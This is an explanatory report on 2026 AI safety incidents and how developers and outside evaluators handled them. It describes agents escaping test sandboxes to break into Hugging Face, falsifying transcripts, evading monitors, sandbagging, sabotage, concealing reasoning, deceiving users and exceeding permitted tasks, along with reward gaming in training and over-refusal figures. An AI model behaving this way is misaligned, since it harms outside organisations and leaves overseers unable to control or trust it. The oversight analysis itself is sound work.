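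In August OpenAI admitted much of what the employees had complained about, though it didn't mention their emails. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which was its most advanced training runs and the models its own staff used. Safety tests were not a priority, and it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Employees had pointed out the gap, but executives put the launch schedule first. Without that warning, a careful company could have made the same mistake, since a test seems less risky than a model at work on real systems.

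### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident happened during a safety evaluation in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. Hundreds of agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to be trying to complete their test and had no separate goal. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, and METR later investigated.

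Capability tests have to leave out some of the safeguards used in public products, but that doesn't excuse poor monitoring, because watching a model doesn't lower its score. To reassure customers, OpenAI has since said that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. That statement also supports the two employees, because it means OpenAI had protections that would have worked and did not apply them to the models it was testing.

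### OpenAI's training pauses

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped every run in its research clusters that let its most advanced models execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

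No published rule required the two-week pause. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for a model that reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI first said on 7 August that a model, Astra, might do so. The pause was therefore a decision by OpenAI's management, though the company did not name who made it. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, when the two weeks were apparently over. It said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Customers could still use its existing models, including Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

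The second pause came in September. A research model used a settings error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI says the monitoring it had added to its training runs detected this. A review of earlier runs found other unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed, and OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in the week before 28 September, and The Insider dates the restart to 1 October, so the pause lasted ten days at most.

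OpenAI cut off the models' internet access when it restarted training. It has since built a control system called Control Room that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to the most advanced research models until somebody repairs it. Control Room makes a future pause easier to carry out, but managers still have to decide to use it. Throughout September's pause, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released at the start of the month.

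### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed its first bad result on Astra unusually quickly. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack skill. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

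OpenAI then tested Astra further. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI could have discounted the score because it suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. Instead, it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

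That triggered the framework's strictest rule, which covers development as well as release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It also limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. The public version can review and repair code but refuses to write demonstration attacks, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI warned customers that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It did not name the people who approved the launch in its announcements.

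Apart from those functions, OpenAI sold the model widely. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that some business customers got it on 3 September, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. The 3 September release came 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical. The restriction therefore limited what Astra would do for users much more than how many people could use it.

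Whether this was safe depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other filters and monitors to catch the rest. But the monitors partly depend on reading the model's written-out reasoning, and OpenAI's results there were unfavourable. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, states that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

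OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this at launch, when it could still embarrass the company. It released Astra anyway, arguing that the evasion happened mostly when testers asked for it and that the model was better behaved overall. As evidence, it cited a trial that gave Astra the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

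The newsletter Transformer called the launch irresponsible. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in an environment similar to those behind the summer's incidents, and that the model wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people to finish its task. Astra is also unusually good at detecting evaluations, so it may have behaved well in OpenAI's tests because it recognised them. The institute's finding makes Astra's perfect record much weaker evidence, though it does not prove that OpenAI's finding was wrong, because different test environments can produce different results. Two OpenAI employees have said publicly that they are "deeply" and "very" worried about developments related to the model.

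### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. The model was more persistent than its predecessor but also more deceptive. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today, attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers but does not name who made it.

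The framework could not have required this decision, because it sets no threshold for deception. The closest rule is a promise OpenAI made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and it appears to have kept that promise. But Jain did not give a numerical standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the next model.

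The announcement came at an inconvenient time for OpenAI, the day before its annual conference for software developers and the same day Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and it launched two more models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, before the next version of Astra was ready.

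That version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic's stock-market debut was days away. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model is also rated Critical for cyberattack skill and is the first OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

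Further training may well have fixed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra in that time. The best evidence would be scores for both models on the same tests of honesty and of staying within their permissions. The checkpoint OpenAI tested would also matter, because the company changed the model shortly before launch. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI thinks some early reviewers missed the last improvements, so safety testers may also have had an outdated version.

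### Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos

In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Its Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require this, because hacking ability alone does not trigger the policy's promises to delay. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions.

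Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos but kept some customers. In June it opened the model to more than 150 organisations, then paused its latest models later that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Selected partners could use a later model, Claude Mythos 5, without cyber safeguards, while the public could use Claude Fable 5, which has them. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's launch of Astra with the restricted release of Mythos. Anthropic's restriction was stricter because it kept the whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI soon offered Astra to all paying users and withheld only some functions.

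Anthropic had also interrupted the training of Mythos Preview. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to write notes to an imagined reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

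The same account includes an example of staff dismissing a bad result without any pressure from executives. Automated monitors had flagged some faulty exercises, but the people who checked the warnings took them for false alarms, so the exercises stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic was adding exercises faster than it could check them, and an overworked reviewer who expects most warnings to be false will eventually approve a bad exercise. The company has since made it harder to dismiss a warning.

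### Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations

Anthropic's decision to stop testing for cyberattack skill is harder to judge, because a company that runs no tests cannot get a bad result. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found signs that Claude models had reached the internet from their test environments, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had gained access to three organisations' real systems.

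The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic with evaluations. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access, although Anthropic had told the models that it had none. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and announced the incidents and the halt on 30 July.

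The tests were harming outsiders, which was a legitimate reason to stop. Anthropic published the halt within a week, together with findings that embarrassed it. It could probably have kept quiet for much longer, since only six of the 141,006 test runs it examined were involved and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's descriptions of the halt were less consistent. Its July statement refers to all cyber evaluations, but on the same day Axios reported a halt to those "that could access the internet". In August, Anthropic described a pause in external tests of unreleased models and a brief pause in internal ones. These may all describe the same decision, but they gave outsiders three different accounts of how much testing had stopped.

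Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). By the end of August it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had convinced themselves that the systems they attacked were simulated, and they were willing to do harm to finish a test. Anthropic had kept investigating and published an explanation that reflected worse on its models than the first. It also planned an independent review with METR.

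Internal tests restarted after the brief pause. External tests resumed after "several weeks", Reuters reported on 31 August. Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check the environment before each evaluation and watch the model while it works. These requirements will make tests slower and more expensive, but they address the reason for the halt.

Stopping tests is most dangerous if training continues, because a model can gain skills that nobody measures. Anthropic reduced this risk by also pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning exercises on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some of the riskiest exercises were still paused.

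### Two readings of the stopped releases

These decisions can support the view that companies keep their commitments when a result is bad enough, or the more sceptical view that they stopped only after incidents had become public and while they had other good models to sell. For each decision, the table shows what the public already knew and what the company could still offer.

| Decision | Relevant incident already public | What the company continued to offer |
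|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of Mythos Preview training, February | None reported | Its released Claude models |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public, April | None reported | Its released Claude models |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations, 23 July | OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but not Anthropic's own incidents | Its released Claude models |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, summer | Its break-in at Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol |
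| OpenAI delays and restricts GPT-6 Astra, August and September | Its break-in at Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Hugging Face and its agents' use of government websites | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The same incidents and the training pause | GPT-6 Astra |

The sceptical view fits OpenAI well. Before July, its executives had been warned that nobody was monitoring tests properly, and they did nothing that would endanger the schedule. The warning was correct, but it took the break-in for OpenAI to require monitoring of all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools.

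That does not prove that publicity made the difference. The break-in gave OpenAI much stronger evidence of danger than the employees' emails had, and a sensible manager might have acted on it even if nobody outside the company had found out. The harm and the embarrassment came together in July, so we cannot separate their effects. Legal pressure was also growing. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

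Anthropic's decisions in February and April count against the sceptical view, because it made them before any of the summer's incidents. But it disclosed the discarded training only on 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful all along, and three days of training is a small loss. Withholding Mythos Preview is better evidence, since Anthropic announced it at the time and gave up public sales. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its capabilities, though, so it is hard to estimate how much the company lost overall.

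A stronger objection is that in each case the company could keep selling something nearly as good, just as OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o if the 2024 tests went badly. So none of these cases shows what a company would do if stopping a release left it with an outdated product and a rival well ahead.

The public record also leaves out most of the cases that would answer the question. Outsiders learn about releases that companies choose to stop and warnings that employees choose to leak, but seldom about bad results that a company ignored without consequences. In September, according to Mother Jones, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around monitors or restrictions, mostly in tests whose results were not public. Outsiders cannot tell what share of such results changed a decision.

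The record supports the limited conclusion that by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic would accept delays of a few weeks and some lost sales because of bad results. OpenAI did so once when no threshold required it. Anthropic did so in April without pressure from a scandal, but there is no comparable public case for OpenAI from before July.

### Staff concerns in November

In late November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models. Some of these models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK. In some tests, staff found the models difficult or impossible to control. Business Today reported that some employees expected to fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

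The sources were anonymous, and Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot assess the danger while the models' characteristics remain secret. But part of the account agrees with OpenAI's earlier report, in September, that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its reasoning. A more capable model could plausibly be better still.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. On 18 November it had publicly acknowledged its training pauses and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said it had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to strengthen security. It also told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

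The July incidents support this, since they happened during tests and one of Anthropic's three involved an internal research model. But the argument is self-serving when a company uses it to justify selling a model it cannot control, because a release gives many more people the chance to misuse the model. If the model is dangerous even inside the company, it is better to restrict its use there or stop training it.

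A company loses more from either response if its competitors carry on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the largest developers agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. No binding agreement of this kind covers the industry.

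## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish

The public would hear about more bad results that companies ignore if outside evaluators could find and publish them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators do something like this from inside the companies. But evaluators can examine an unreleased model only on terms its developer accepts, and those terms give the developer several ways to influence what the public reads.

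### What evaluators need from a developer

The developer chooses its evaluators, and it can benefit from that choice even if it doesn't pick friendly ones. For example, a company worried about how its models behave during training could invite experts who only test finished products. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that agreements OpenAI announced in November let it, in many cases, approve each member of the evaluators' teams and choose which of its employees they talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Apollo Research's announcement confirms the restriction on interviews.

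Access determines which claims an evaluator can check. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can measure how often it lies. To find out whether training taught it to lie, they would need training records, earlier checkpoints and conversations with the people who trained it. Evaluators also need time. Some testers said OpenAI gave them a few days in 2025, which may be enough to run standard tests but not to follow up a strange result.

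Money is a less direct influence. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside testers, in cash or free use of its models. It promises not to tie payment to results, but an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

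Finally, evaluators need permission to publish. Editorial control is a developer's power to approve, change or block what an outside evaluator publishes, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 gave OpenAI a lot of this power. They require its written approval for publication and class an evaluator's own discoveries about an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator who objected to these restrictions would have had trouble telling anyone what they were.

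OpenAI also said that it reviews publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy can catch honest mistakes, but it gives a company broader power than reviewing for confidentiality, because a company can much more easily call an interpretation it dislikes inaccurate than claim it is a trade secret.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Such terms are best documented for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, because the investigators described theirs in detail. On 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave their answers on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

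Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, because the agents that started cheating had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, but OpenAI would probably have welcomed a "yes".

The agreement left out three of METR's other topics: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. OpenAI limited the review period to 26 June–13 July, and nearly all the records the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, notes that agents had used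 unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The team could not investigate either activity.

OpenAI at first gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits, starting on 5 and 15 August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some transcripts they already had.

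The extra time affected what the investigators could claim. One of their main findings is that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. The original transcripts would have been a poor basis for that estimate, because a search for signs of intrusion mostly finds agents that took part. The investigators credit OpenAI's willingness to share more data. Their plan to publish a report may also have helped, since any gaps OpenAI left would have appeared in it.

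The team could not run experiments on the internal model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to its own researchers as well. They also could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. Agents running this model had taken part in the attack, though they accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI help, so a longer stay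 might have reduced their reliance on the model.

### What OpenAI removed and what the investigators changed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' written-out reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them as such. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of transcript length. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

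OpenAI's influence went beyond redactions. It also commented on the draft, and in response METR and Redwood made corrections to their report and changed its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". OpenAI published a separate account of the incident, which drew partly on their work but which they did not see before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the investigators' report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

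The investigators say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also admit in a footnote that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. The drafts are private, so readers have to take their word that the conclusions did not change, and cannot tell how much the emphasis did. Emphasis matters in a 91-page report because most people will read only the beginning or a news story about it.

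*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* included findings that embarrassed OpenAI, among them that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts and that a model OpenAI was selling had joined in. A reader commenting on the forum copy therefore went too far in arguing that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. OpenAI's strongest influence was over the questions. Whatever the investigators concluded about seven of them, they could not tell the public whether the incident was isolated.

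### The September promises and the October talks

In September Dario Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. In a public letter that month, evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access inside the companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

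In private talks, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person. Reuters reported no similar shift at OpenAI. The sources were anonymous, and a demand made during negotiations is weaker evidence than a signed contract. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

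Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe "all" of its discussions, so it may have described some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. While new evaluators learned how its models operate, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on their reports and approve them. New evaluators do make mistakes, which is a good reason to let Anthropic comment but not to require its approval, since that would let the company block a correct but unwelcome report.

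This distinction may matter for Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, they had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. The open letter argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture now has a reason to care whether Anthropic is pleased with Faculty's staff, even though they may well be capable and honest.

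OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is a much better rule than the requirement for written approval in its 2025 contract excerpts. But OpenAI had agreed to different terms with METR and Redwood for another review that summer.

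In that review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

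METR and Redwood had agreed to these limits and said they expected more openness in future. There was also a sound reason to withhold details of the weaknesses, since a description of how to escape monitoring could help an attacker or even a model do so. But that does not explain why the evaluators couldn't say whether OpenAI had removed something important.

### The agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the agreements as support for the September White House accord, in which leading AI companies agreed to independent assessments. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

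Apollo's publication terms are the most developed. It will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Each report will include the questions Apollo could not assess, and Apollo is allowed to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. Together with the rule against redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, these terms come close on paper to the editorial independence OpenAI promised.

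The rules on publishing what employees say are tighter. Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that several OpenAI researchers had told them of unauthorised message boards since at least May. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed confirmation or separate evidence before publishing this. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but evaluators often learn where to look from such remarks.

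If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Such an employee therefore cannot tell the evaluators about a buried test result in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise".

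The scope of the work is also narrow. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment, which covers one very large reinforcement learning run, is "less expansive" than this proposal. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's tests and cannot tell the public what it finds about models that only OpenAI uses. Apollo Research has four months, though it argued in a November post that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access".

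Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will help OpenAI monitor and correct models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish some findings. The Information, as relayed by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the chance that OpenAI might make such an offer again gives Goodfire a stronger reason to please it than any fee would.

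thezvi welcomes the agreements but observes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator with that task could have discovered before July that executives had ignored warnings about unmonitored tests. The closest thing planned is a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to carry out. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Since this is only an intention, OpenAI can still drop it without breaking a contract.

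### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, an arrangement in which the evaluator needed neither the developer's money nor its approval as a customer. They published the results on 27 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how its models behaved without those safeguards.

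Anthropic and OpenAI both published unfavourable findings about each other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour, especially when users asked for help with misuse. Techzine reports that this behaviour included giving detailed instructions for biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were weaker against jailbreaks in some tests. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also refused up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up.

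A rival has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. The two companies also know they are about to publish findings about each other's models, which discourages unfair attacks but may encourage politeness. Trade secrets caused little difficulty because each company only sent requests to the other's models and didn't see their code or training data.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the models were already on sale, so a bad result came too late to stop a launch, and each company could reply that its newest model was better. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 during the test period. The arrangement was also fragile. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access over a dispute about Anthropic's terms of use, though both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests. Mutual testing also cannot easily replace embedded evaluators,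 because a company is especially unlikely to let a direct competitor examine its unreleased models.

### Trade secrets and possible remedies

The companies told evaluators they feared that embedded staff could carry secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable, because evaluators such as METR work with several competing developers. A company seeking a valuation of a trillion dollars or more can lose a great deal if a training method leaks, and the leak can't be undone.

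Often, though, an evaluator can report a danger without revealing the developer's secrets. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes twice as often after a new stage of training. The developer may have good reason to keep the training method secret, but the evaluator can still tell the public what it needs to know, which is that a recent change in training doubled the rate of concealment.

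Commercial secrets are sometimes hard to separate from information about safety. OpenAI removed details about the length of the agents' transcripts to protect its intellectual property. A competitor could use these details to estimate how long OpenAI's models can keep working and how much computing power it gives them. But an agent that can work for longer may also be more dangerous, so the same details would help outsiders judge the risk. One person who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments.

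Companies can protect many secrets without controlling what evaluators publish. In the monitoring review, OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The companies have also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would be workable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the public would lose one of the few groups able to compare them.

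The easiest remedy for the remaining problems is to let evaluators say when redactions matter. METR has already done this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The terms on which evaluators may publish have varied a lot within a single year.

| Assessment in 2026 | What the public receives | What evaluators may tell readers about redactions |
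|---|---|---|
| METR's review of four companies, February–March | A report | Whether important information is missing |
| Monitoring review at OpenAI, July–August | A broad summary | Nothing, unless OpenAI agrees |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | A 91-page report | Whether important information is missing |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, agreed in November | Two reports | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

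Four companies accepted this kind of disclosure in the spring, so it evidently does not make assessments impossible. If a developer would agree to only one remedy, this is the one to ask for, because it reveals no secrets and lets readers know when a reassuring conclusion rests on an incomplete report. But a statement about redactions does not cover changes of tone and emphasis. Readers know about such changes in the Hugging Face report only because the investigators chose to mention them.

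A fixed review period would stop a company from delaying a report until it no longer matters. The Hugging Face report came out ten days after the investigators' last visit, which shows that OpenAI can review a long and sensitive document quickly. The summary of the monitoring review came out ten weeks after the work ended, though some of that time may have been spent writing it or fixing the weaknesses. A good rule would allow more time for security flaws than for other findings, but the deadline should be set before the evaluators start, when neither side knows how bad the findings will be.

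An arbiter could settle disputes over what counts as a secret. In August the evaluators negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe each redaction, and if they disagreed, the evaluators could only warn readers that something important was missing. A neutral person with technical knowledge and a duty of confidentiality could read the disputed passage and decide whether the evaluators may publish it. Companies would probably object to showing their secrets to another outsider, but using a government body that already tests unreleased models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would add little risk.

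Anthropic says that in the long term, money for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources, but it is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent. Pooled funding would help evaluators who now depend on a few large customers, and it could support groups that no developer would choose. But METR's experience suggests that it would not be enough. METR took no fee from OpenAI, yet concern about whether companies would keep inviting investigators still affected how it wrote its report.

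This is why the open letter's demand for protection from retaliation may matter more than its other requests. Contracts could guarantee that an evaluator keeps its access until the agreed end date, whatever it publishes, and that employees can speak to it without risking their jobs. But a contract for one assessment cannot make a company invite the evaluator back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and developers without uniform rules. That imbalance will probably last as long as companies can choose whether to be evaluated.

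## OpenAI staff who raised or shared safety findings

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees for much of what they learn. A tester knows when her team drops an exercise or cuts a month of work to a week, and she may have read the email in which an executive overruled a warning. The public knows about OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o and the unmonitored tests of 2026 mainly because employees talked to reporters. A company that wants to hide a bad result therefore has to keep its staff quiet, and OpenAI once used money in its contracts to do this.

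### Silence and equity in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned that April and refused to sign, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox then revealed the terms, and OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher wording, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

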